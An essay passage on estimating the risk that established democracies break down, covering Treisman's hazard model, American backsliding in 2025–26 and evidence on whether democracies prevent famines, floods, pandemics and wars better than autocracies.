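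### How much evidence is enough?

Values may affect the answer as well as the choice of question. Richard Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that scientists have to decide when evidence is strong enough to accept a hypothesis. No hypothesis is certain, so the decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want much more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction. Philosophers now call this the argument from inductive risk.

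A government that wrongly accepts that "liberal democracies are safe by default" may fail to prevent a catastrophe, while one that wrongly rejects the claim may waste money or adopt harmful emergency powers. Someone who thinks the first mistake is far worse should demand much stronger evidence of safety.

Heather Douglas extends the argument to the data in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*. She describes a 1978 study of rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic chemical. Over the next fourteen years, three groups re-examined the same liver slides and reached different conclusions about how many showed cancer. Missing real tumours would make dioxin seem safer and encourage weak regulation, while seeing tumours that weren't there would encourage needless regulation. Douglas thinks scientists judging doubtful cases should consider which error would do more damage. V-Dem's experts face similar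 doubts when they judge whether a flawed election was free and fair.

The classic reply is that scientists should report probabilities and leave others to weigh the consequences and decide. Richard Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, points out that a batch of polio vaccine might be safe enough for pet monkeys but not for children. The evidence is the same in both cases, so no single level of evidence can be enough for every use.

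A forecaster could do the same with a 5% chance of catastrophe. Suppose a precaution costs 1 billion dollars and would certainly work. Two countries can use the same forecast and reach different decisions. The precaution is worth buying for a country that stands to lose 100 billion, because its expected loss is 5 billion, but not for one that stands to lose 10 billion, because its expected loss is half a billion.

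Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that reporting a probability of 5% means accepting the hypothesis that it is 5%, which again requires judging whether the evidence is good enough. Jeffrey's defenders can answer that having a 5% degree of belief is different from accepting a further claim about that number, just as being nervous is different from believing that one is nervous. That seems right for an ideal reasoner who simply has a degree of belief, but real forecasters have to construct theirs. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019) observe in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values* that forecasters make many optional choices in doing so, including which definitions and models to use, which data to trust and when to stop looking for errors.

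Forecasters can protect themselves by being vague. If they don't trust 5%, they can say "between 1 and 20%", and if they don't trust that, they can say they don't know. The UN's climate panel encourages its contributors to do roughly this when the evidence doesn't support a precise figure. But vaguer claims are less useful, and Hicks and colleagues argue that no formula can determine the right balance. Advisers are under particular pressure to be definite. Katie Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, concludes that policy advisers have to make value judgments for practical reasons, even though critics rightly found faults in Rudner's original argument.

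Jeffrey still seems right that forecasters should aim to report a probability that doesn't depend on how bad the outcome would be. If they raise 5% to 10% because catastrophe would be terrible, and a minister then multiplies the 10% by the size of the loss, the seriousness of the catastrophe is counted twice. Rudner and Douglas are right that nobody can estimate the probability without making choices. When a reasonable choice of model or definition changes the result substantially, forecasters should publish both results instead of silently picking the safer one.

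### Finding the real disagreement

These problems are easier to manage if people fix the membership, outcome, baseline and date of a forecast, then change them one at a time. For example, an optimist might give a 1% chance of catastrophe, meaning human extinction by 2100, while a pessimist gives 65%, meaning the breakdown of at least one established democracy by then.

They agree to start from a common version of the question. The members are the countries that were established democracies at the end of 2025, and the outcome is that more than half of them have broken down by 2100. The baseline is ordinary politics and business without special interventions. Extinction counts as the breakdown of every member. The numbers below are invented.

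| Version of the question | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|
| Common version | 6% | 20% |
| Members: all 87 democracies in V-Dem's count | 10% | 26% |
| Outcome: at least one breakdown | 50% | 65% |
| Outcome: human extinction | 1% | 8% |
| Baseline: effort frozen at today's level | 9% | 24% |
| Date: 2050 | 2% | 7% |

The two people's estimates were originally 64 percentage points apart, but in the common version the gap is only 14 points. Changing the membership or the baseline moves both estimates by similar amounts, so the two people don't disagree much about either. Extinction accounts for 7 of the remaining 14 points, and democracies failing while humanity survives accounts for the other 7. Data on past breakdowns could help resolve the disagreement about democracies failing but would be of little use on extinction.

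The optimist and the pessimist could divide the outcomes further. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates extinction from the irreversible collapse of civilisation and from a permanent loss of human control, and they could estimate each of these separately. Suppose they also agree on a 4% chance that comfortable autocracies will permanently replace every democracy, but only the pessimist would call that an existential catastrophe. Better forecasting will not resolve this disagreement, because it is about what matters. By contrast, their estimates of extinction differ eightfold for the same event, baseline and date, so that disagreement is empirical.

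## How often do established democracies break down?

Democracies have often broken down when they were poor and young, but almost never when they were rich and old. Political scientists have used this record to estimate the yearly risk of breakdown for a country like the United States, and most of their estimates are far below 1%. The decline of American democracy in 2025 has raised the question of how reliable these estimates are.

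### Wealth and survival

The best-known evidence comes from *What Makes Democracies Endure?* (Przeworski et al., 1996), which followed 135 countries year by year between 1950 and 1990. It counted a country as a democracy if it held elections that the opposition had some chance of winning, and classified doubtful cases as dictatorships. Of the 101 democracies in the study, 40 became dictatorships. The richest of these was Argentina, where income was about $6,000 per person in 1975, the year before its generals seized power. Wealth seemed to help existing democracies survive but not to create new ones, since dictatorships became democratic at all levels of development.

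A threshold like this is only the highest value seen so far, and later breakdowns can raise it. Daniel Treisman, a political scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, wrote in a 2018 article for Good Authority, a political science site, that no democracy had failed with an income above $22,000 a head or after surviving for 65 years. *Is democracy in danger?* (Treisman 2021), a longer draft, raised the income figure to about $26,000 because two of the ratings he used recorded a breakdown in Hungary in 2018. (These studies use different price bases, so their dollar figures are not directly comparable with the Argentine one.) Probably no income makes a democracy invulnerable, but the United States, at $55,000 a head in 2018, was still more than twice as rich as any democracy that had failed, leaving aside those that fell to foreign armies.

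### Treisman's hazard model

Treisman wanted an estimate of risk that took more than income into account. His main data come from the Polity project, which rates countries from −10 to +10 and goes back to the early nineteenth century. A country with 6 or more counts as a democracy, and it breaks down when its score falls below 6. The main model covers 3,656 country-years of democracy. It is a survival model, the kind that medical researchers use to study how long patients live, and it has roughly this form:

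*h* = *h*₀(*t*) × *r*₁^*x*₁ × *r*₂^*x*₂ × …

Here *h* is the hazard rate and *h*₀(*t*) is a baseline that can rise or fall as the democracy ages. Each *x* is a characteristic of the country, such as its growth rate, and each *r* is the factor that multiplies the hazard when that characteristic rises by one unit. For economic growth the factor is 0.92 per percentage point, so a country whose economy shrinks by 10% has about 2.3 times the hazard of one with no growth. Doubling a country's income cuts the hazard by about a third, while each earlier breakdown multiplies it by more than four. Long experience of democracy and democratic neighbours also protect a country, though the evidence on neighbours is weaker. Treisman found no clear effect of having a presidential rather than a parliamentary government.

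In the 2018 article, Treisman estimated that the yearly risk of breakdown in the United States had fallen below 1 in 3,000 by 2016. The risk was 78 times higher in Germany in 1932 and 203 times higher in Chile in 1972, the year before General Pinochet's coup. Those multiples imply yearly risks of no more than 2.6% and 6.8%. Someone using the model in 1932 would have given German democracy at least a 97% chance of lasting another year, and Hitler ended it in 1933. This is consistent with the model, since most fragile democracies survive most years, but it shows that a country can be close to collapse while its estimated risk is still quite low.

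The 2021 draft gives an estimate for each of four rating systems, using the latest data then available. The last column is simple arithmetic that assumes a constant yearly rate.

| What counts as failure | Yearly risk, United States | Risk over a century |
|---|---|---|
| Falling below Polity's threshold | 0.04% | 3.9% |
| Ceasing to be a democracy of either kind in V-Dem's ratings | 0.07% | 6.8% |
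| Losing the status of "free" in Freedom House's ratings | 0.6% | 45% |
| No longer meeting the Lexical Index's electoral test | 0.00002% | 0.002% |

The highest yearly figure is 30,000 times the lowest, partly because a country can lose Freedom House's "free" status without its democracy ending, so that row describes a milder event. Estimates of actual breakdown also vary enormously. Przeworski applied his own model to the United States, using its income and its 23 past changes of party in the presidency, and got a yearly risk of 1 in 1.8 million. Treisman advises readers not to take the exact numbers too seriously, and thinks they are mainly useful for showing which comparisons make sense. For America's risk to reach that of Chile in 1972, its economy would have to shrink by about 62% in a year.

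The model did fairly well when Treisman tested it. He fitted a simpler version, with only income and state strength as predictors, to data up to 1999 and used it to predict how many democracies would fail between 2000 and 2018. It predicted 22 failures by Polity's definition and 24 by Freedom House's, and there were 22 by each. It did much worse with V-Dem's ratings, predicting 19 failures when there were 40.

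These tests mostly involve countries very unlike the United States. In the Polity data, 73% of all breakdowns happened in countries that had been democratic for less than 20 years and had incomes below $10,000 a head. The model may therefore be good at estimating how much riskier Mali is than Brazil, but the American figure comes from extending the same curve into a region with no failures. Skeptonomics' *Data Doesn't Rule Out Democratic Backsliding in the US*, a blog post, estimates the risk without such a curve. In its data, every democracy that reached the age of 50 was still a democracy ten years later, but the uncertainty is so wide that the true chance of failure over those ten years could be as high as 14%, or about 1.5% a year. That is some 45 times Treisman's figure. According to the post, its method exaggerates the uncertainty because it estimates the risk at age 50 separately from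 the risk at 51. The truth is probably much closer to Treisman's estimate than to 1.5%, but we can't establish that from the data alone.

The chance that the model is wrong can matter more than the number it produces. Suppose someone is 90% confident in a yearly risk of 1 in 3,000 and thinks there is a 10% chance that the real risk is 1% a year. Their estimate for the century is then

(90% × 3.3%) + (10% × 63%) = 9.3%

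About two thirds of this comes from the possibility that Treisman's model is badly wrong about rich, old democracies.

### From one country to thirty

At a yearly risk of 1 in 3,000, one country has a 3.3% chance of breaking down within a century. If thirty countries each face that risk and their fates are independent, the chance that at least one of them breaks down is about 63%. The expected number of breakdowns is almost exactly one. (This treats all thirty as being as safe as the United States, which is generous to younger democracies like Taiwan.)

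The fates of the thirty democracies are not independent, and this changes the risks for the group in two opposite ways. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a great crisis this century, such as a world war, in which each country would have a 50% chance of breaking down. Without the crisis, each has a 0.8% chance. The overall risk for any one country is still 3.3%.

| How the countries' fates are linked | At least one of thirty breaks down | More than half break down |
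|---|---|---|
| Independent | 63% | practically zero |
| Possible shared crisis | 25% | 2% |
| All survive or all fail | 3.3% | 3.3% |

If each country's own risk stays the same, correlation between failures makes it less likely that at least one democracy will fail but far more likely that most will. It therefore raises the risk that liberal democracy will end.

In 1940 Germany overran six democracies, Denmark, Norway, Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and France. Treisman excludes foreign occupations when he gives the highest income and greatest age at which democracies have failed. That is reasonable for studying whether democracies collapse from within, but a forecast of catastrophe should include these cases, because conquest is one of the few things that has ended several democracies at once.

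### The United States in 2025 and 2026

On V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 1, the United States fell from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025, its lowest score since 1965, and V-Dem no longer classifies it as a liberal democracy. According to Pew Research Center's *Multiple indicators show a decline in the health of America’s democracy*, V-Dem's measures of how far Congress and the courts constrain the president fell to their lowest levels in over a century. Other ratings of the United States fell by much less. Freedom House, for example, lowered its score by 3 points out of 100. V-Dem's scores for the United Kingdom and Italy also fell in the same year, from 0.75 to 0.69 and from 0.69 to 0.64 respectively.

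V-Dem still rated the United States an electoral democracy, so this was backsliding rather than the breakdown to which Treisman gave such low odds. In a November 2023 talk, summarised in Stanford's *The Global Democratic Decline Revisited*, he had argued that American democracy was extremely unlikely to break down but that its quality could quite plausibly erode.

Even so, the events of 2025 weaken the case for his approach. In the 2021 draft he also modelled the loss of V-Dem's liberal status, and reported that the recent American risk was extremely low on every measure he used. The United States has now lost that status. Until then, the richest country to lose it was Poland, at $25,000 per person, and the longest-standing was Portugal, after 44 years. The United States was more than twice as rich as Poland and had held the status for over 50 years. A single surprise does not refute a probability,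 but wealth and experience clearly gave less protection against this kind of decline than the model implied. That is a reason to be at least somewhat less confident in what the same predictors imply about breakdown.

Backsliding also raises the risk of breakdown in Treisman's own model, since a country with a lower score is closer to breakdown. In the version that uses V-Dem's ratings, a drop of 0.1 in the electoral score multiplies the yearly risk by about 3.6. If the United States had such a drop, its yearly risk would rise from 0.07% to about 0.26%. That is still small for any one year, but if the score never recovered, the risk over a century would be 23%.

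Polity, the source of Treisman's headline figure, goes further than V-Dem. It cut the American score to +5 in 2020, below its threshold for democracy, and in January 2025 it wrote that the country was "no longer considered a democracy". If the 2020 score is right, American democracy broke down within two years of an estimate that put the yearly risk at about 1 in 2,500. Treisman rejects that score as inconsistent with Polity's usual practice. He seems right about 2020 at least, because voters removed a president that year and he left office despite trying to stay.

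The midterm elections of November 2026 were a better test of whether Americans could still remove their rulers. The Democrats won both chambers of Congress (Colvin, Jalonick and Weissert, 2026, *Democrats win the US House and Senate*, Associated Press). Turnout was an estimated 49%, which is very high for a midterm (Kenworthy, 2026, *The 2026 US Midterms*). The political scientist Frances Lee had predicted in September that the president's party would lose seats, as it normally does, and had called this "falsifiable optimism". She concluded in an interview after the vote that she had been too cautious (Sides and Lee, 2026, *What the midterm showed about American democracy*). Donald Trump, who had said he would accept only "honest" results, accepted them at once, and the losing candidates had so far conceded. Republican legislators in North Carolina had redrawn the electoral map to win 11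 of the state's 14 House seats, but the Democrats looked likely to hold 10.

This is hard to reconcile with the view that American democracy has already broken down. Whether it is recovering is less clear. McFaul (2026), in *Democracy in America Bent but Did Not Break*, thinks that Trump's "autocratic project" is winding down and that any further attempts to undermine democratic institutions over the next two years will fail. Okafor (2026), in *What the Midterms Taught Us About the State of America's Democracy*, argues that American democracy is still "in the red" despite the result. Freedom House's *US Democracy Tracker* (2026), which covers July to mid-October, rates only one of eight areas as stable and expresses "serious concern" about government accountability and media freedom. An election alone repairs neither, though a Congress controlled by the other party can at least investigate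 the president. V-Dem has not yet published a score for 2026, and the next presidential election is not until 2028.

### Brownlee and Miao against their critics

Brownlee and Miao claimed in their 2022 article "Why Democracies Survive" that backsliding is not closely linked to breakdown. Brownlee explains their case in *Jason Brownlee Believes We Underestimate Democratic Resilience*, an interview on the Democracy Paradox podcast. Freedom House counted 116 electoral democracies at the start of the 2010s and 115 at the end, so there was no great wave of breakdowns. Brownlee compares backsliding to a business cycle because institutions usually recover after some years of decline. He thinks industrial wealth protects democracy because it goes together with competitive political parties that have real support in society. Turkey is the exception, since it was much richer than other democracies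 that had failed when Recep Tayyip Erdoğan made himself its strongman, but Brownlee sees no sign that other countries are following it.

Their most striking finding is that, from the end of the Second World War to about 2000, breakdowns without earlier backsliding outnumbered breakdowns with it by nine to one. This ratio measures how often breakdown followed backsliding, but a citizen of a backsliding country wants to know how often backsliding leads to breakdown. If there were 90 sudden breakdowns and 10 that followed backsliding, the risk would depend on how many democracies had backslid in total. If only 12 had, 10 of those 12 would have broken down, but if 100 had, only 10 in 100 would have. Brownlee separately says that backsliding democracies usually recover, and his case depends on that claim rather than on the ratio.

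The ratio also comes from a time when soldiers overthrew many democracies, often with little warning. Treisman shows that coups have since become much rarer. Of the countries that have lost Freedom House's "free" status since 1972, 76% lost it because elected leaders undermined democracy from within. Treisman attributes this share to the fall in coups and stresses that takeovers by elected leaders are not historically unusual. So backsliding may now be a better warning sign than it was in 1970, even though democracies are no more fragile overall.

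In *The Danger is Real*, a scathing response to Brownlee and Miao's article, the political scientist Yascha Mounk (2022) accuses them of trying to revive a dead consensus instead of seriously examining current trends in backsliding. Their forecast about breakdown has held up well so far, at least for the richest democracies. But Mounk's complaint looks stronger after 2025, because a theory that treats backsliding as temporary gave little help in predicting how severe it would be.

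Another critic, Tom Ginsburg, suggested that some fear of tyranny is useful because it keeps people alert. Brownlee replies that too much alarm can distract politicians from the economic problems that voters care about more. Ginsburg's point also affects how to read the historical rates, because established democracies survived partly thanks to the journalists, judges, voters and protesters who defended them. McFaul, for example, credits the result in 2026 to two years of democratic resistance. A low historical rate therefore reflects the risk with that effort included, rather than the risk by default.

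Sheri Berman, a political scientist at Barnard College, thinks scholars should have expected democracy's current troubles. Her essay *Democracy’s Troubles Should Be No Surprise* (Berman 2026), in the April issue of the *Journal of Democracy*, returns to the theorists who tried to explain the democratic collapses of the 1920s and 1930s. They did not believe that wealth alone protected democracy. Economic growth helped because it tended to create a large middle class, reduce inequality, give poorer people hope of rising, and foster loyalties that cut across party lines, so that opponents on one issue could be allies on another. In Berman's view, growth no longer has these effects, especially in the United States, where inequality is higher than in any other rich country, social mobility has declined, and party now lines up with education, region and ideology.

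Germany is Berman's main example of a rich country where those conditions were missing. Before the First World War it was the richest country on the continent, and experts considered its 1919 constitution exemplary. But it was rich only by the standards of its day. Przeworski's admittedly rough guess puts German income in 1933 at about $1,500 a head, a quarter of Argentina's in 1975. If absolute wealth protects a democracy, Germany can be treated as a poor country. If what matters is how a society shares its wealth and whether its citizens trust one another, the comparison with the present is more worrying. Berman accepts that the democracies that failed between the wars were new.

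The statistical evidence gives Berman's explanation little support. Przeworski and colleagues listed declining inequality among the things that help democracies last, but Treisman found no sign that unequal democracies fail more often. He could not test polarisation properly because he found no reliable measure that covered enough countries and years. One that he rejected rated the United States in 2020 as more polarised than Germany in 1932 or Rwanda in 1994. There is therefore weak evidence against the inequality part of Berman's explanation, while the polarisation part remains untested. Her account fits the American decline well, but she wrote it afterwards, so the fit is weaker support than a successful prediction would be. Treisman admits that our uncertainty about what really keeps democracies stable "is itself disturbing".

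### Five thousand years of states

All these studies compare modern democracies with one another. The researcher Ben Garfinkel instead considers the whole history of states, which makes democracy look much less secure. The first states appeared about five thousand years ago, and almost all states since then have been dictatorships. Some small states in ancient Greece came close to democracy for a couple of centuries. Democracy became common only in the past two hundred years, with a major reversal in the middle of that period.

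Two centuries is not long for a social trend. Europeans began hunting witches in large numbers in the early sixteenth century and had practically stopped by the early eighteenth. Garfinkel also gives examples of trends that have lasted, such as the spread of Christianity and Islam, which has not reversed after well over a thousand years. On balance, he estimates an roughly 80% chance that a substantially smaller share of people will live in proper democracies in a thousand years than today, if people and states still exist then.

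A reader objected that Garfinkel had mixed two reference classes. One is all past states, which does look bad for democracy. The other is all trends that had lasted about two hundred years, for which Garfinkel gave examples but no count. He wrote that such trends often reverse, but "often" could mean 5% of a very large number. The reader thought a forecast nearer to 50% would be wiser until somebody counts them.

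This is a good objection and hard to answer. Historians could pick well-documented periods, list every trend that scholars have mentioned, and check how many lasted. For the late Roman Empire, the list would include the rise of Christianity and the cult of the sun god Sol Invictus, which soon died out. But people are more likely to have recorded the trends that lasted, especially in older periods, so the count would probably make trends look more durable than they were.

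Garfinkel's forecast sounds far gloomier than Treisman's in large part because it covers a longer period. An 80% chance over a thousand years corresponds to a constant risk of about 0.16% a year, or 15% a century. The reader's 50% corresponds to 7% a century. Treisman's annual risk of 1 in 3,000, if it somehow held for a thousand years, would give a single country a 28% chance of breaking down. The comparison is rough because Garfinkel's forecast is about the share of the world's people living in democracies and allows democracy to decline and recover in between.

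The remaining gap depends on whether we can learn anything about rich industrial states from ancient and medieval ones. No state before the nineteenth century had an educated, urban population with modern incomes, so Treisman would have good reason to leave early states such as Babylon out of his data. Garfinkel largely accepts that industrialisation helped democracy spread by making elites less afraid of ordinary voters' demands and more afraid of the consequences of denying people the vote, but he doubts that those conditions would survive widespread automation.

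## Are democracies better than other states at preventing disasters?

A democracy can last for centuries and still protect its people badly. Researchers have compared democracies with other states on famine, natural disasters, war and COVID-19. Democracies usually do better, but how much better varies a good deal, and some of the advantage seems to come from wealth and competent administration rather than from elections.

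### Famine

The economist Amartya Sen (1999) argued in *Democracy as a Universal Value* that no independent democracy with a relatively free press has ever had a substantial famine. Famines mostly kill the poor, who often can't afford food even when there is some to buy. A government can save them by paying them to work on public projects. In a democracy, newspapers report the hunger, opposition parties blame the government for it, and ministers who do nothing risk losing the next election.

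Sen mainly compares India with China. India's last famine under British rule was in 1943, and famines stopped once the country had elections and a free press. In China, nearly 30 million people died in the famine of 1958–61, and the government went three years without correcting the policies that caused it. Wealth cannot explain this difference, because China was in many ways doing better economically than India.

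Ignorance at the top can't explain the famine either. *Democracy, Autocracy, and Emergency Threats* (Stasavage, 2020) recounts that China's leaders argued about the famine at a conference in 1959, and that Mao Zedong's chief critic there lost all his posts. Information helps only if rulers have a reason to act on it. Some autocrats do act, as a Chinese emperor did during a drought in 1012, when he sent the stricken areas thirty thousand bushels of a hardier rice and officials to teach farmers how to grow it. But in 862 another emperor kept requisitioning food from starving provinces to feed his armies. People's survival depends much more on who is in charge under autocracy than under democracy.

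The main challenge to Sen comes from Bihar, a state in democratic India that suffered a severe food crisis in 1966–67. In *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention*, Myhrvold-Hanssen (2003) uses this case to question both Sen's evidence and his assumptions about what motivates governments. Far fewer people died in Bihar than in the Bengal famine of 1943, so whether Bihar is a counterexample depends largely on what Sen means by a "substantial" famine.

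Whether Sen's claim holds also depends on how "democratic" is defined. *Sen on famines and democracy* (2005), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, argued that Zimbabwe was a democracy in the sense that matters for Sen's theory, because Robert Mugabe could not go on ruling against the people's wishes and the press, though harassed, would have reported a famine. This was too generous, since Mugabe lost the first round of the 2008 presidential election and kept power through violence. Still, anyone who stops counting a country as a democracy only after it has a famine is making Sen's claim true by definition.

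Sen himself says famine is in many ways the easiest case to analyse. It develops over months, reporters can photograph it, governments know the remedy, and the victims can vote. An engineered pandemic or a nuclear war has few of these features, so Sen's evidence is much less relevant to either.

### Why rulers pay for protection

Selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues set out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), offers a reason why democratic rulers spend more on protecting everyone. Every ruler needs the support of some group to stay in power. If the group is small, the cheapest way to keep its loyalty is to pay its members directly. If it is large, as in a democracy, there are too many members to pay each of them enough, and the ruler does better by providing things that benefit everybody.

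Suppose a country of 2 million people has 1 billion dollars to spend. The ruler can divide the money among supporters or build flood defences worth 2,000 dollars to each resident.

| Supporters the ruler needs | Cash for each supporter | Value of flood defences to each supporter |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 army officers | $1,000,000 | $2,000 |
| 500,000 citizens | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| 1,000,000 citizens | $1,000 | $2,000 |

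The defences are worth 4 billion dollars to the country as a whole, four times what they cost, but a ruler who depends on the officers will give them the cash instead.

The theory is hard to test because states whose rulers need broad support also tend to have free newspapers, independent courts and higher incomes. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, argued that the original tests failed to separate the size of the ruling group from other features of democracy, and that much of the evidence disappears when the two are separated. The theory may still be right, but it is unclear how much of democracies' better record it explains.

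### Floods and earthquakes

*The Death Toll from Natural Disasters* (Kahn, 2005) found that democracies and countries with better institutions had fewer deaths from natural disasters, based on data from 73 countries between 1980 and 2002. It also found that rich countries had fewer deaths than poor ones, despite having about as many disasters.

Democracies are often rich, so a fair comparison has to adjust for income. *Political development predicts reduced human cost of flooding* (Vesco, von Uexkull and colleagues, 2025) models deaths from 2,225 floods between 2000 and 2018, given each flood's severity, the number of people in its path and the area's level of development. Floods killed fewer people where governments were accountable to citizens. The difference was modest for a typical flood but substantial for the deadliest ones, which are more relevant to the risk of catastrophe.

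Recent armed conflict predicted flood deaths better than any measure of democracy. When Vesco and colleagues tested their models on 311 later floods, the best predictors were conflict and government effectiveness. Accountability, effectiveness and peace tend to occur together, so the researchers can't tell exactly how much each contributes. Bangladesh also complicates the link between democracy and fewer deaths. PRIO's *Peace and good institutions save lives from floods*, a summary from the researchers' institute in Oslo, presents the country as a success, but V-Dem rated it an electoral autocracy in the late 2010s.

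State capacity, the ability to carry out policies, seems to matter at least as much as elections. *State capacity and vulnerability to natural disasters* (2021) finds that countries with larger public sectors, and countries that raise more of their revenue from income taxes, are better at preventing harm from extreme events. Ahlbom and Povitkina argue in *Gimme Shelter* (2016) that democracy is not enough to protect people where officials are corrupt or incompetent. Most established democracies have capable states, so their record is probably better than the average for all democracies.

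### COVID-19

In the first two years of the pandemic, autocracies seemed to do much better than democracies. Knutsen and Kolvani (2022), in *Fighting the Disease or Manipulating the Data*, compared official deaths up to September 2021 with estimates of excess mortality, which is the number of deaths above that expected from earlier years. The figures are averages per 100,000 people, and the last column is the sum of the other two.

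| | Official deaths | Deaths missing from the official count | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91 more democratic countries | 116 | 51 | 167 |
| 81 more autocratic countries | 39 | 152 | 191 |

Autocracies appeared to do better mostly because they counted fewer of their dead. Estimated total deaths were not very different in democracies and autocracies, and once Knutsen and Kolvani allowed for age, income and other factors, democracy by itself had no clear effect on deaths. State capacity had a large effect. Moving from the least to the most impartial administration was associated with about 320 fewer deaths per 100,000.

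Democracy and impartial administration also seem to reinforce each other. Among states with administrations at least roughly as impartial as Mexico's or Poland's, the more democratic ones had fewer deaths, but among the worst-run states, the more democratic ones may have had more. The estimates of excess deaths are not entirely independent evidence, because the model that produced them included V-Dem's democracy scores among its 121 predictors.

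Other studies have results somewhat more favorable to democracy. Jain, Clarke and Beaney, in *Association between democratic governance and excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic*, found fewer excess deaths in more democratic countries, though Knutsen and Kolvani point out that an early version of the study covered only 78 countries and left out China, India and most of Africa. Neumayer and Plümper (2022), in *Does ‘Data fudging’ explain the autocratic advantage*, found the same pattern in 93 countries with relatively reliable data, but the effect was only marginally significant and weakened when they added 65 countries with less reliable data. There is good evidence that autocracies had no general advantage, but only weak evidence that democracies had one. Neumayer and Plümper's study and Knutsen and Kolvani's both stop in 2021, before China lifted its restrictions and the virus spread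 through most of its population.

### Getting rid of leaders who fail

Elections also let people replace a bad leader without a coup or waiting for the leader to die. Quiroz Flores and Smith (2013), in *Leader Survival and Natural Disasters*, found that leaders who need broad support are more likely to lose office when a disaster kills many people. Leaders who rely on a small group are threatened by the disaster itself, and the number of deaths matters much less. So only leaders who need broad support have a strong personal reason to keep the death toll down.

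Voters do not apply this punishment consistently. Stasavage doubts that Americans have ever faulted a president for ignoring an epidemic, and notes that Woodrow Wilson did little about the influenza of 1918 and suffered little criticism for it. Stasavage wrote this in August 2020, and voters removed Donald Trump three months later, though they had many other reasons to do so.

Democracies also remove leaders only after a failure has happened. The political theorist David Runciman thinks democracies are good at recovering from crises partly because they can replace leaders this way, but doing so helps only with disasters that a country can survive.

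### War between democracies

Established democracies have rarely, if ever, fought one another, a pattern political scientists call the democratic peace. One explanation is that citizens bear the costs of war and can punish leaders who start one, but that alone doesn't explain why democracies sometimes attack autocracies. Citizens may also be particularly unwilling to attack another democracy. In *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace*, Tomz and Weeks (2013) asked people in Britain and the United States about a military strike on an unnamed country that was developing nuclear weapons. Support was roughly 20 to 40% lower when the country was a democracy.

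A perfect record of peace between democracies could partly be luck, because wars are rare and democracies were rare for most of history. Suppose one in twenty pairs of states consists of two democracies, and fifty pairs go to war. If democracy made no difference and the wars were independent, the chance that none of the fifty pairs consisted of two democracies would be 0.95⁵⁰, or about 7.7%.

Critics also suggest that trade, wealth or a common enemy such as the Soviet Union kept the peace. Imai and Lo (2021), in *Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace*, calculated that such a hidden cause would have to be 47 times as common among pairs of democracies as among other pairs to explain away the link between democracy and peace. Trade and wealth seem unlikely to differ that much, so the democratic peace is probably real, at least in part.

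But the peace between democracies covers few of the most dangerous rivalries. V-Dem rates five of the nine nuclear-armed states as autocracies (Russia, China, India, Pakistan and North Korea). Only six of the 36 possible pairs of nuclear powers consist of two democracies, and none of those six is a serious rivalry. The peace also depends on the states remaining democratic and on their leaders feeling bound by it. In January 2025 Trump declined to rule out using force to take Greenland from Denmark, a fellow democracy and ally.

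### Why prevention loses votes

In the selectorate example, voters give the ruler full credit for flood defences. Suppose instead that each voter's 2,000 dollars of protection is spread evenly over fifty years, and voters count only what they receive before the next election, four years away. The defences are worth 160 dollars to each voter, and a ruler who needs a million votes will again do better by giving each of those voters 1,000 dollars.

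Real voters seem to behave a little like this. Stasavage cites research by Healy and Malhotra, which found that American voters reward the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparation. Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar of preparation saves about 15 dollars of later damage. Voters can see relief arriving, but it is very hard for them to tell whether a precaution has worked. When a new influenza appeared in 1976, President Gerald Ford tried to vaccinate the whole country. The strain turned out to be mild, and critics on the left and right attacked him.

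In *Institutional Capacity for Natural Disasters*, the political scientist Jennifer Bussell finds that wealth and perceived risk are the clearest predictors of how much a country invests in preparing for disasters, but that they explain little where politicians have no electoral incentive to prepare or the bureaucracy is weak. In a later book, Bussell argues that ruling elites prepare when past disasters make them fear losing power in the next one. Taiwan and South Korea fit this argument well. Taiwan built a national health command centre after the SARS outbreak of 2003, South Korea passed new laws after an outbreak of MERS in 2015, and both contained COVID-19 early without national lockdowns. The United States ranked first in the main index of pandemic preparedness in 2019, but it had no comparable recent experience and did worse than most Western democracies. This pattern is worrying because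 governments may not prepare for dangers that nobody has yet experienced.

People who are not yet born cannot vote, and standard government accounting gives them little weight. American agencies have discounted future benefits by 2 to 7% a year. At 7%, an agency that valued preventing a death today at $7 million would value preventing one a century from now at about $8,000. Autocrats have no obvious reason to care more about the unborn, so this weakness of democracies doesn't clearly give autocracies an advantage.

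Foreigners have no votes either. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so a government that counts only American lives ignores about 96% of the benefit of preventing a global disaster. A country of five million people has almost no selfish reason to pay for a worldwide warning system, even if it would be cheap for the world as a whole. For the same reason, voters may tolerate risky research or pollution when other countries would bear most of the harm.

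Civil liberties can also make disasters harder to prevent. In January 2020 China could close off Wuhan without worrying about courts or protesters, which few democracies could have done. But the authorities had first suppressed news of the outbreak, which is much harder where journalists are free. Knutsen and Kolvani cite a study by Edgell and colleagues which found that governments that violated democratic standards during the pandemic, for instance by jailing journalists, did not have lower death rates as a result. Taiwan and South Korea used phone data to trace infected people, within legal limits. So civil liberties hindered the response to this pandemic less than many people feared. They could be a greater obstacle if a small group were secretly building a biological weapon, since police in a free country cannot search everyone's home.

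### What ordinary accounting recommends

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, Shulman and Thornley argue that one democracy, the United States, spends less on preventing catastrophes than would be worthwhile for its own citizens. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and consider nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. Using mainly Ord's estimates, they put the risk at 17% or more over a century and about 1.85% over the next decade. On these estimates, the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

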